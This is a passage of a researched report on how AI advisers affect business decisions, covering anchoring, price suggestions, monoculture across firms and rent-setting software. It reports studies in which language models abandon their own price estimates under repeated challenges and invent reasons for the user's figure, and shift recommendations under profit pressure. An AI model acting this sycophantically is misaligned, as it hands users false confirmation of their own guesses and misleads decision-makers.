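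distance to an even split = ½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This is 0.51 for a model that recommends the option 90 percent of the time, 1.61 at 99 percent and 2.76 at 99.9 percent. A prompt strong enough to overturn the recommendation at 90 percent might therefore have no visible effect at 99 or 99.9 percent.

To test this, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either stop production and find the source or keep producing and monitor the contamination. In each dilemma, one option fitted the values that vendors train for, and the other served profit or efficiency. Each model answered 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure toward the profit or efficiency option: shareholder returns, a financial crisis or competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favored the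 values option without pressure chose the other option in most runs under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it favored the first option without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the further training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

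The two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta, provide the best evidence because they differ only in further training. That training clearly gave the model a leaning it had lacked and made its answers harder to change. But the comparison exaggerates the loss of flexibility. In the ten dilemmas where the version without this training favored the first option, it chose that option only 58 percent of the time on average, so it had hardly any recommendation to reverse. A small model that has not learned to follow instructions may also have been choosing almost at random. The further training covers both instruction following and values, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

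A model that resists pressure may also be giving good advice. Park based his dilemmas on real cases, including a salmonella outbreak, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Takata airbag recalls. Neither commercial model ever reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty, and many boards would want that. Resistance to pressure matters more where reasonable companies disagree. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation under 78 percent of the pressures and Claude under 11 percent, so a company's choice of vendor affected what advice it could get.

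Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, so his claim that better prompting cannot solve the problem goes beyond what he tested. He also left out Google's Gemini because it refused to answer many of the questions.

In a second test, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. The further training reduced the share of rankings that put shareholders first from 69 to 28 percent and raised the share that put customers first from 8 to 42 percent. The rankings still favored some groups over others almost as much as before. When a company asks such a model to rank its projects, the ranking also reflects a view of whose interests come first, and the vendor can change that view with an update.

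### Suggested prices and "Are you sure?"

A model may respond strongly to a number in the prompt even if it barely responds to a company's circumstances. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected over 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini for the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The models received the costs, target margin and competitors' price ranges. When the prompt didn't suggest a price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT $56.97.

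In other runs, the prompt also mentioned a price that someone had suggested. The source of the suggestion ranged from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey. In a separate experiment, the model first gave its own price. The researchers then asked whether it was sure and added that "in fact" someone had suggested another price. The table shows both results, averaged across sources.

| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Claude's change when the suggestion came first | GPT's change when the suggestion came first | Claude adopts it after one challenge | GPT adopts it after one challenge |
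|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 | 83.5% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

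For the moderate suggestions on either side of the model's usual price, the anchoring index, calculated here from averages instead of medians, is 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT. The index suits these data better than the weight of advice because some of GPT's movement was not toward the suggestion. When an intern suggested $58, GPT's average price rose by $6.07 to about $63, well above the suggestion. A general rise like this mostly cancels out in the index.

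Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since McKinsey's price could reflect market research that the product description lacked. A suggestion of $52 lowered Claude's price by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey and by $2.66 if it came from an intern. Both models also moved a smaller share of the way toward prices that made less sense, as people tend to do with advice that is far from their own estimate.

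Claude's responses to challenges are much harder to defend. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48, heard that an intern had suggested $160, and switched to exactly $160. It then justified the new price by placing the shirt in the luxury category. The price ended at $160 in 12.6 percent of conversations after one challenge and in 83.4 percent after up to five. The later challenges repeated the suggestion more insistently but added no evidence. GPT never adopted the $160 price.

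This is better described as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the evidence, than as anchoring in the strict sense, because the model's own figure came first. Every challenge in the experiment included a price and a source, so the experiment does not show that "Are you sure?" is enough on its own, although its summary gives that impression. Testing that would require a challenge that expresses doubt without suggesting a number.

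The researchers tested a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. The suggestions had little or no effect on its answers, so the results may not extend to all models. Removing information about the target margin and the cost of winning customers made neither Claude nor GPT more resistant to the suggestions.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested sycophancy by including flawed instructions in three of their scenarios. One involved a product intended for the whole world and defined broad adoption as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted this definition, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned it. Another asked the models to invent the cause of an accident for a client report, and all except DeepSeek refused. Each kind of flaw was tested in only one scenario, so the results illustrate the problem but are too few to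 rank the models.

### Whether newer models are less anchored

Researchers at Auburn University and the University of Tulsa tested 48 models on investment questions (Schmitt 2026, *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, Auburn University). They asked each question in a neutral and a biased version. They used 25 such pairs for each of 11 biases (LeCompte, *AIs Only Human?*). In one anchoring test, the models received everything they needed to value a stock, and the biased version added that it had traded at $50 a year earlier. The old price influenced the valuations. The models were also more likely to recommend a bond described as having a 90 percent chance of keeping its credit rating than one described as having a 10 percent chance of losing it, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

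Newer models were less prone to both errors but much more averse to losses. Suppose a project has an even chance of earning $3 million or losing $2 million, for an average gain of $0.5 million. An adviser that counts losses double would value it at minus $0.5 million and reject it. Bini, Cong and colleagues similarly found that more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. In their tests, telling models to decide rationally reduced the biases.

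Other evidence on newer models is mixed. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less anchored. But Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites work by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) found that the size of the effect varied substantially between models.

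A model's confidence may affect anchoring more than its age does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that models followed anchors when they were unsure and resisted them when they were confident, whether or not their answers were correct. Strategic forecasts are uncertain almost by definition, so tests with factual questions could understate how much anchors affect them.

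Jhang's design comes closer to the strict definition of anchoring. The prompt presents the same number either as the output of a random-number generator, like Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, or as a figure from a reliable source. The difference between the number's effects in the two cases shows how well the model distinguishes information from noise. Cohen and Hage-Youssef's experiment had no random price, so it could not make this comparison.

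Anchors can also reach a model through the documents that a manager uploads. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long analyst reports on companies and found that the models' investment views agreed with the analyst's rating much more often when the report included it. Fake ratings influenced the models too, and larger or more advanced models were not reliably more independent of the ratings. A planning team that uploads last year's budget with its question could get a proposal that repeats much of that budget.

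### Optimism in share price forecasts

Models can also start from a figure that is too high. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for each of 500 randomly chosen cases and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0 percent, while the past returns averaged 1.38 percent and the returns that followed averaged 1.12 percent. Monthly growth of 2.0 percent compounds to about 27 percent over a year, compared with 14 percent for growth of 1.12 percent. This fits the higher forecasts that executives made for Nvidia after consulting ChatGPT.

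GPT-4o's forecasts were also overconfident. Its ranges were supposed to contain the actual return 80 percent of the time but did so only 69 percent, while ranges taken directly from the past returns achieved 78 percent. Although its forecasts were optimistic, the returns that fell outside its ranges were most often above them, because it underestimated how often a stock makes a very large gain.

In a separate test, GPT-4o ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week, in 1,283 contests. It favored stocks that had recently risen, but returns in these data tended to reverse, so its rankings were worse than chance. The most effective prompt, which had it first reflect on research about this mistake, reduced the tendency by only about 30 percent. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to forecast the whole market, their answers closely resembled GPT-4o's,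 so firms that use different models may still make the same errors.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and current systems forecast many events about as well as professionals. But they may still be optimistic about a plan that the user obviously favors. In Axios' *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious* (2025), the finance professor Andrew Lo argues that the models' optimism makes them prone to agree with whoever is asking. The article suggests asking for the case for and against an investment.

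### How a manager's own number comes back

Suppose a manager thinks the T-shirt should sell for $78. If the manager asks Claude for a price without mentioning $78, Claude will recommend about $64, and the $14 difference is a reason to reconsider. If the question mentions that a colleague suggested $78, Claude will recommend about $70. If the manager objects to the first answer and cites the colleague's $78, Claude will almost certainly recommend $78 and give reasons for it. The manager now seems to have an expert second opinion that matches their own, even though they supplied the number.

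The cost is partly a loss of accuracy. Assume that the manager and the model each have a typical error of $10, that their errors are unrelated, and that the manager averages the two prices:

| What the model does with the manager's number | Typical error of the final price |
|---|---|
| Never sees it | $7.10 |
| Moves halfway toward it | $7.90 |
| Adopts it | $10.00 |

The greater danger is false confidence. In the last row, the final price is no better than the manager's first guess, yet it seems to have the support of two sources. If the manager presents it at a meeting as the AI's recommendation, colleagues who would have questioned a hunch may accept it, and they cannot know where it came from.

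The loop also distorts the usual measures. A company's log would list an AI recommendation of $78 and a manager's choice of $78, which counts as full adherence. The weight of advice can't be calculated here because the advice equals the manager's first estimate. A researcher could easily conclude that the manager relies heavily on AI, when the manager's estimate had actually influenced the AI's recommendation.

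Managers can avoid most of this by writing down their own figure, asking the model in a new conversation without including that figure in the prompt or any uploaded documents, and keeping the first answer. To measure the effect for its own decisions, a company can ask the model the same question a few hundred times in separate conversations, with a high figure in half and a low one in the rest, and calculate the anchoring index from the answers.

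## Theory and simulations of many firms using the same model

A manager who keeps their own number out of the prompt may still get the same answer as every competitor who consults the same model. This is called algorithmic monoculture, and it means that one flaw in the model hurts every firm at once, just as one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same variety. Less obviously, a shared model can leave the firms worse off as a group even when nothing goes wrong and its advice is better than what each firm had before.

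### Why a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this with a model of two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human reviewer or with an algorithm available to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either reviewer. However, the two reviewers make independent errors, while two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

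A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates. The best would earn a firm $100,000 a year, and the other two $40,000 each. A human reviewer ranks the best candidate first 60 percent of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks the best candidate first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise. The table shows what a firm can expect to earn, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

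| | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewer | $65,200 | $61,600 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $73,600 | $64,000 |

A firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms will use it. Each then earns $64,000, $1,200 less than if both had kept their reviewers.

Two independent reviewers who each miss the best candidate 40 percent of the time will both miss them 16 percent of the time (40 percent of 40 percent). A shared algorithm misses the best candidate 20 percent of the time, and then neither firm hires them. The firm that hires second gains nothing from the algorithm, because the best candidate has already been hired or is at the bottom of the list. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all drivers because each has a reason to take it.

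In this example, sharing the algorithm hurts the firms only if it finds the best candidate between 75 and 84 percent of the time. If it were less accurate, only one firm would use it, because the other would do better with its own reviewer. If it were more accurate, both firms would do better sharing it than using their reviewers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival is less accurate, and so more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Many standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but not all do. In one well-known model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In a simulation with 15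 candidates and another type of error, the second firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples are small. With three candidates, two firms lost about 4 percent by sharing the algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. But they can also construct cases in which sharing turns an overall gain into a loss, so the theory sets no general limit on the harm. It shows that a shared algorithm can hurt a group of firms, but not how often or by how much.

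### From job candidates to investment projects

The example works the same way if the two firms are choosing among three small companies to acquire instead of three people to hire. Only one firm can buy each company, and a shared chatbot could lead both to overlook the best one. The same is true of patents and building sites.

Many strategic options, however, are open to several firms at once. Two retailers can both enter Poland, for example. A more accurate shared ranking helps both if they would not compete there. If they would compete for the same customers, sharing a ranking could hurt them more than it does in the hiring model, because both can choose the top option and then have to split the profit.

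The assumption that an option is worth the same to every firm is also weaker for investments. An office building may be worth about the same to any buyer, but the value of an acquisition depends on what the buyer already sells. If firms tell a chatbot enough about their own business, the same model may give them different rankings for good reasons.

The model probably overstates how independent firms would be without AI. Executives read the same market reports and hire the same consultants, so they may already overlook the same opportunities. The model also assumes that firms follow the algorithm exactly, but the managers at Zara and Zalando often overrode theirs. An override that slightly lowers a firm's own expected profit can still benefit the industry if it leads the firm to an option that all the other firms have missed.

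### When a shared model does little harm

Raghavan has since revisited the case against monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed.

The most common objection is that a shared model can shut the same people out of every opportunity. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however many models employers use. This also applies to projects if each needs only one backer, but not when several firms can choose the same option. They give the example of film awards, where one actor could win every prize if all the juries used the same ranking. Ten investors could also all back one start-up when they would otherwise have backed ten different ones.

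Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared model wastes information. They discuss a model by Peng and Garg in which the loss can be large. With enough firms, independent rankings fill almost every job with one of the best candidates, while a single imperfect ranking leads firms to repeat the same mistakes. But if very large errors are common enough, this result reverses, and independent rankings do no better than hiring at random. Firms in that model cannot choose which ranking to use. When they can, the best possible total is at most twice what the firms achieve, according to a result by Kleinberg and colleagues that Hedden and Raghavan cite. That limit still allows a serious loss, although Hedden and Raghavan expect the loss to be much smaller in most cases.

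A shared model can also be better than separate ones if it combines their information. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms did worst when they all used one ordinary assessment of each candidate. They did better when each firm made its own assessment, and best when they all used the average of those assessments. If each assessment has a typical error of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the average of ten has a typical error of about 0.16.

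Someone still has to make the separate assessments first, and Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may be too expensive to be practical. The assessments also need to have different errors. Asking one chatbot the same question ten times averages out random variation in its answers but not a bias that all ten share. Averaging answers from several vendors helps only if their models make different mistakes.

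The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most convincing concerns learning over time. Suppose a new type of product is the best available, but the first few attempts to sell it happen to fail. Firms that learn from the same system will all give up on it. With three separate systems, each with an independent 30 percent chance of rejecting the product too early, all three would do so only 2.7 percent of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, users who always pick what looks best are more likely to miss the better of two options if they share all their information than if they learn in separate groups.

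A little experimentation can prevent much of this loss. Large online platforms already show users some less promising results to learn about them, and a few users who ignore the recommendations can have the same effect. Firms seem less likely to experiment with strategic choices, since few will buy a company that looks like a bad investment so that others can learn from the result.

### Whether competition makes firms choose differently

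Hedden and Raghavan point out that drug companies using the same algorithm would not all want to develop its top-ranked compound, because only one of them could patent it. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) models how strong this incentive to differ is.

Suppose two firms use the same AI tool to choose between two product ideas, one worth $3 million and the other $2 million. If both firms choose the same idea, they split its value. If both chose the better one, each would earn $1.5 million, and either firm could earn more by switching alone to the $2 million idea. But if both switched, they would earn only $1 million each. If the firms use the same strategy and cannot coordinate, the stable outcome is for each to choose the better idea 80 percent of the time. A firm then earns $1.8 million on average from either idea, so neither gains by changing its strategy.

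| How often each firm chooses the better idea | Chance that both choose the same idea | Combined expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.0 million |
| 80%, the stable outcome | 68% | $3.6 million |
| 60%, the best for both together | 52% | $3.8 million |

Competition therefore makes the firms differ, but less than would be best for them as a group. A firm that chooses the better idea more often considers its own gain and ignores its rival's loss. Raghavan proves more generally that firms' choices become more diverse as the number of competitors grows or as crowding reduces payoffs more, but never more diverse than would be best overall.

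The tool can limit how far firms differ. In Raghavan's model, users can change how often the tool gives each answer, but they cannot make it give a lower-ranked answer more often than a higher-ranked one. If the tool ranks a worthless idea second and a good one third, a firm will get the worthless idea at least as often as the good one. The firm might gain by switching to a tool that is worse on average but ranks the good idea higher. Raghavan also had language models play a word game that rewards valid answers nobody else gives, and which model did best depended on how much competition it faced.

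Raghavan acknowledges that this assumption is stricter than reality. A firm can give a chatbot confidential information or ask for ideas that its competitors are unlikely to have.

### Whether language models can differ on purpose

Asking language models to give different answers from one another works only partly, according to an experiment in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026). People and 16 language models completed open-ended tasks, such as naming any city in the world. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another player's answer, and the rest were rewarded for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer when people played other people and each model played a copy of itself.

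| Players earned a reward for | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Giving different answers | 27% | 4% |

With an incentive to differ, the models agreed less often than when they had no reason to match or differ, but they still gave the same answer almost seven times as often as people did. Pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies of the same model, but were still worse than people at avoiding each other's answers.

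The models' written reasoning often included the right idea of choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason in the same way can easily settle on the same obscure answer. Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself made little difference. Having the model write a long list of valid answers and then choose one at random helped more. The experiment did not test business decisions, but a company that wants an unusual strategy might similarly do better to ask for thirty options and choose among them using its own knowledge than to ask for one option that rivals won't think of.

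Ballestero and colleagues use an example to show how this could lead firms to hire less productive people. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms each have enough jobs for a quarter of the applicants. Each firm's AI can screen either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If one AI reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73 percent of the people hired are highly productive. If both read the same documents, the figure is 69 percent, because an applicant whom one firm underrates gets no fresh assessment from the other. If each AI chose its documents at random, they would match half the time, for an average of 71 percent. Two copies of a model that prefers CVs would do worse than this average because they would match more often. The researchers calculated these figures and did not measure them in real firms.

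Markets can give firms information that helps them spread out. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76 percent of requests went to one company, which was the most common first choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When that company ran out of trucks and raised its prices, some agents switched to others. Showing the agents how much capacity each company had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the benefit that shippers got from the market. Dividing the agents among the three AI vendors had no clear effect, although five to ten runs per condition may have been too few to detect a small one.

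Firms making strategic choices rarely have such a signal. A trucking company can show that it is fully booked today, but a firm usually keeps its plan to enter a market secret until it has spent much of the money.

### Whether AI makes firms copy each other

Firms can also become more alike through herding, or copying the visible choices of other firms. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd by repeating an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the current price, earlier trades, and a private hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Participants herd if they would follow the majority regardless of their own hint.

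Hansen and Lee used four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Across versions of the experiment, the models followed their own hints in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. In Hansen and Lee's later detailed results (2026), the professionals herded in about 5 to 6 percent of decisions and the models in none.

The models avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored what they could infer from earlier trades about other traders' hints. In one version of the experiment, the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades, so following the majority can be profitable. In one such round, most earlier traders had bought and the price had reached 62. Claude estimated that the asset would be worth 30 if its own hint was bad, and decided to sell in that case. The correct estimate, which accounts for the earlier trades, was 83, so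 Claude should have bought even with a bad hint.

When Hansen and Lee gave the models explicit guidance on how to maximize profit, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions in this version, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15. Changing only the amount of money at stake had almost no effect. A bank that tuned a model for trading would probably give it similar guidance, so the low rate of herding in the original experiment may not predict how that model would behave.

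The result also provides little evidence about monoculture, because Hansen and Lee gave each copy of a model its own hint. Real copies would often start with the same information and could reach the same decision without imitating anyone. Commenting on the study in *AI and Financial Stability*, Liu asks what private information an AI would have in practice, since almost all of its information is public.

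Models may also conform readily when they have no information of their own. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which groups of 50 AI agents repeatedly chose between two options after seeing one another's choices. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement. The options were meaningless, so the agents lost nothing by conforming.

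Shared advice and herding can also reinforce each other. Suppose a board sees four rivals enter a new market, and each rival's judgment is right 70 percent of the time. If the odds were even beforehand and the four judgments were independent, the chance that the market is good is about 97 percent. If all four followed the same AI forecast, the chance is only 70 percent. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two effects of a shared forecast. The forecast makes a run of identical choices more likely, and it gives observers a reason to discount the run. A board that doesn't know its rivals used the same forecast would put far too much trust in their agreement.

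### How to measure whether firms are too alike

Outcome homogenization is agreement among separate decision-makers' outcomes beyond what independent decisions would produce. For rejected proposals, a simple measure is:

homogenization ratio = observed share that every firm rejects / share expected if firms decide independently

Suppose three firms evaluate the same proposals and each rejects 20 percent of them. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject the same proposal 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If this actually happens 8 percent of the time, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 10. A ratio of 1 means that the firms all reject the same proposal no more often than chance predicts.

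Ratios from different settings are hard to compare because the highest possible value depends on how often firms reject proposals. If three firms always agree, the ratio is 25 when each rejects 20 percent of proposals, but only about 1.6 when each rejects 80 percent.

Plans and texts need a different measure because firms do not simply accept or reject them. Researchers can convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, calculate how similar each pair of lists is, and average the results. This average pairwise similarity can rise because a chatbot gives every plan the same structure and polished style, even if the firms plan to do different things. It can also hide groups of firms with similar plans. Suppose ten firms form two groups of five, with identical plans within each group (a similarity of 1) and completely different plans between groups (0). The average is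 0.44, the same as if all ten plans were moderately alike. Researchers should therefore also record the actual decisions, such as which markets the firms will enter, and look at the distribution of similarities.

Both measures need a baseline, because firms can agree for good reasons. Suppose each firm has a 92 percent chance of rejecting any proposal in the weakest tenth and a 12 percent chance of rejecting any other. Each firm then rejects 20 percent overall. Even if the firms judge every proposal separately, about 7.9 percent of proposals will be rejected by all three, for a ratio of 9.9. A ratio of 10 could therefore come almost entirely from weak proposals, without any shared model.

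Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same problem in research on how often language models agree. Earlier studies compared models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would predict. If two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong 68 percent of the time. But models tend to fail on the same hard questions, which raises their agreement. Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and accounted for differences in difficulty. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the predicted level.

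Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that exposed a blind spot common to all the models would look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated to one another, and their excess agreement appeared only after the researchers added models from other developers. In a second data set of 451 mostly open models, agreement seemed to be linked more to the models' developer or family than to the questions' topic, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present.

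They recommend deciding on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. When every firm using AI rejects a proposal, the proposal could be bad, or the firms might all be making the same mistake. To tell the difference, researchers need outside evidence, such as the decisions of comparable firms that did not use AI or the later success of rejected proposals that someone else funded.

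## Whether firms that use AI become more alike

The best evidence on real firms that get recommendations from the same system comes from the United States, where many competing landlords set apartment rents with the same software and researchers have worked out which landlords use which program. Rents, like hotel prices, are not strategic choices. Investment and innovation are closer to strategy, but the data on them are much poorer.

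### Rent-setting software

The software suggests a rent for each type of apartment and length of lease, and the property manager can accept or change it. Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of the suggestions. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studies the effects using annual data on rents and occupancy in 50 large metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. In 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. The researchers searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to find out when each management company adopted the software and which program it chose. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments used it. Nearly all of these used either RealPage's YieldStar or a competitor's program, Lease Rent Options (LRO). RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but kept the two programs separate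 through 2019.

Rent-pricing software can help landlords adjust rents faster when demand changes. It can also lead them to charge the rents that earn the most for all its users together, as a single owner of all the buildings would. Calder-Wang and Kim call the second effect coordination, but they do not claim that the landlords agreed to anything.

The evidence for faster reactions is strong. During the recession, from 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it in the same metropolitan area. During the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Coordination would not make landlords undercut their neighbors in a recession, so the recession result points to faster reactions. The recovery result could come from either faster reactions or coordination.

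The researchers looked for coordination by comparing small neighborhoods within the same metropolitan area. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. The share of neighbors using the other program made no significant difference. The table shows what different explanations predict for a program's users as more of their neighbors adopt it.

| Explanation | Users' rents | Users' occupancy |
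|---|---|---|
| Faster reactions when demand falls | Lower | Lower |
| Faster reactions when demand rises | Higher | Higher |
| The neighborhood is becoming more popular | Higher | Higher |
| Coordination | Higher | Lower |
| Costs are rising in the neighborhood | Higher | Lower |
| What the researchers found | Higher | Lower |

In a recession, landlords without the software keep their rents too high and lose tenants to landlords who have it. As more buildings adopt the software, fewer overpriced buildings remain, so each user gains fewer tenants from them and has to charge less. In a boom, the reverse happens. Faster reactions to the market move rents and occupancy in the same direction, as does a neighborhood's growing popularity. Neither explanation fits the data, but coordination and rising costs both do.

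Rising costs are a weaker explanation than they appear in the table, because they should raise rents no matter which program the neighbors use. But an effect may exist even if it is not statistically significant, so the researchers also tested for coordination more directly.

### How the test for coordination works

Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They estimate that a typical building that raises its rent alone by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its demand. If all the buildings in the data raised their rents by 1 percent, demand for them would fall by only 1.3 percent, because tenants would have fewer cheaper alternatives. Landlords who act together can therefore set rents further above their costs.

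The researchers could not observe landlords' costs, so they could not tell from rents alone whether landlords were coordinating. The average rent in the ten cities was $1,431 a month, according to slides by Calder-Wang and Kim. In the simplest pricing model, a landlord acting alone would reach this rent by adding $439 to a cost of $992. Landlords who coordinated might reach the same rent by adding $464 to a cost of $967.

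The test is which of these costs is more believable. If a building has many close substitutes nearby, its owner cannot charge as much above cost, but the substitutes should not affect what the owner pays for repairs. A pricing model that implies cheaper repairs wherever there are more substitutes is probably wrong.

For 2009 to 2017, the test favored coordination over independent pricing among users of RealPage's program (test statistic 2.93) and, separately, among users of LRO (2.67). Values above 1.96 are significant. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs, or of full coordination across both after RealPage bought LRO. Because the test compares only two models at a time, it can favor one that fits better even if both are wrong.

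If landlords coordinated, they charged an average of $25 more per apartment each month in 2019 than they would have independently, or about 1.7 percent of the average rent. The figure for 2009, when fewer buildings had the software, was $14. With about 4.2 million apartments using the software nationwide, $25 each comes to $105 million a month. That is $1.26 billion a year, but the paper's annual total is about $1.5 billion. The slides have a figure of $53 per apartment instead of $25 because they assume full coordination across both programs after the purchase.

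The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated that coordination by landlords cost renters more than that in 2023, at $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent. It assumed that landlords coordinated, citing Calder-Wang and Kim's research, so its estimate is not independent evidence of coordination.

### Shared information, shared errors or coordination

The smallest estimate in the debate is a rent increase of about 1.5 percent, from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. Doane, Froeb and colleagues use this estimate in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* to argue that the harm was minor. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the size of the effect but disagree about what caused it and how much it matters.

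Doane and colleagues argue that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full. Average occupancy in US apartments was 94.3 percent in February 2026. If a landlord raises the rent and the neighboring buildings have no vacancies, tenants can't move there, so competition from those buildings was already doing little to hold the rent down. This is a good explanation for a small effect, but it does not show that there was no effect.

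They also argue that sharing data can lower rents. A landlord who can see that rivals have empty apartments expects them to cut their rents and has to compete harder. Better forecasts also give landlords less reason to keep an apartment empty, hoping someone will pay more next month. Both effects would lower rents and fill buildings, but Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and emptier buildings where more neighbors used the same program. The arguments are based on models and simulations rather than rent data, and two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

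Shared information could also raise rents without coordination, for example if it showed every landlord that demand was stronger than they had thought. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test this in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They calculate which costs would be consistent with the observed rents if each landlord priced independently, whatever information the landlords had. If none of those costs is plausible, better information alone cannot explain the rents.

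Another possibility is that the firms share an error. Landlords often raise rents when demand is strong, and their apartments fill anyway. Software trained on such data without accounting for the strong demand would greatly underestimate how much rent affects tenants' choices, and would recommend rents that are too high to every landlord using it. Calder-Wang and Kim list this among several ways landlords could appear to coordinate without intending to. It would be a clear case of algorithmic monoculture, although here the error would benefit the firms at their tenants' expense.

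### Why the cost of overriding matters

Landlords can coordinate through software only if they follow its recommendations. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage pushed users to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically. Managers who wanted to reject a recommendation had to give a business reason for each floor plan.

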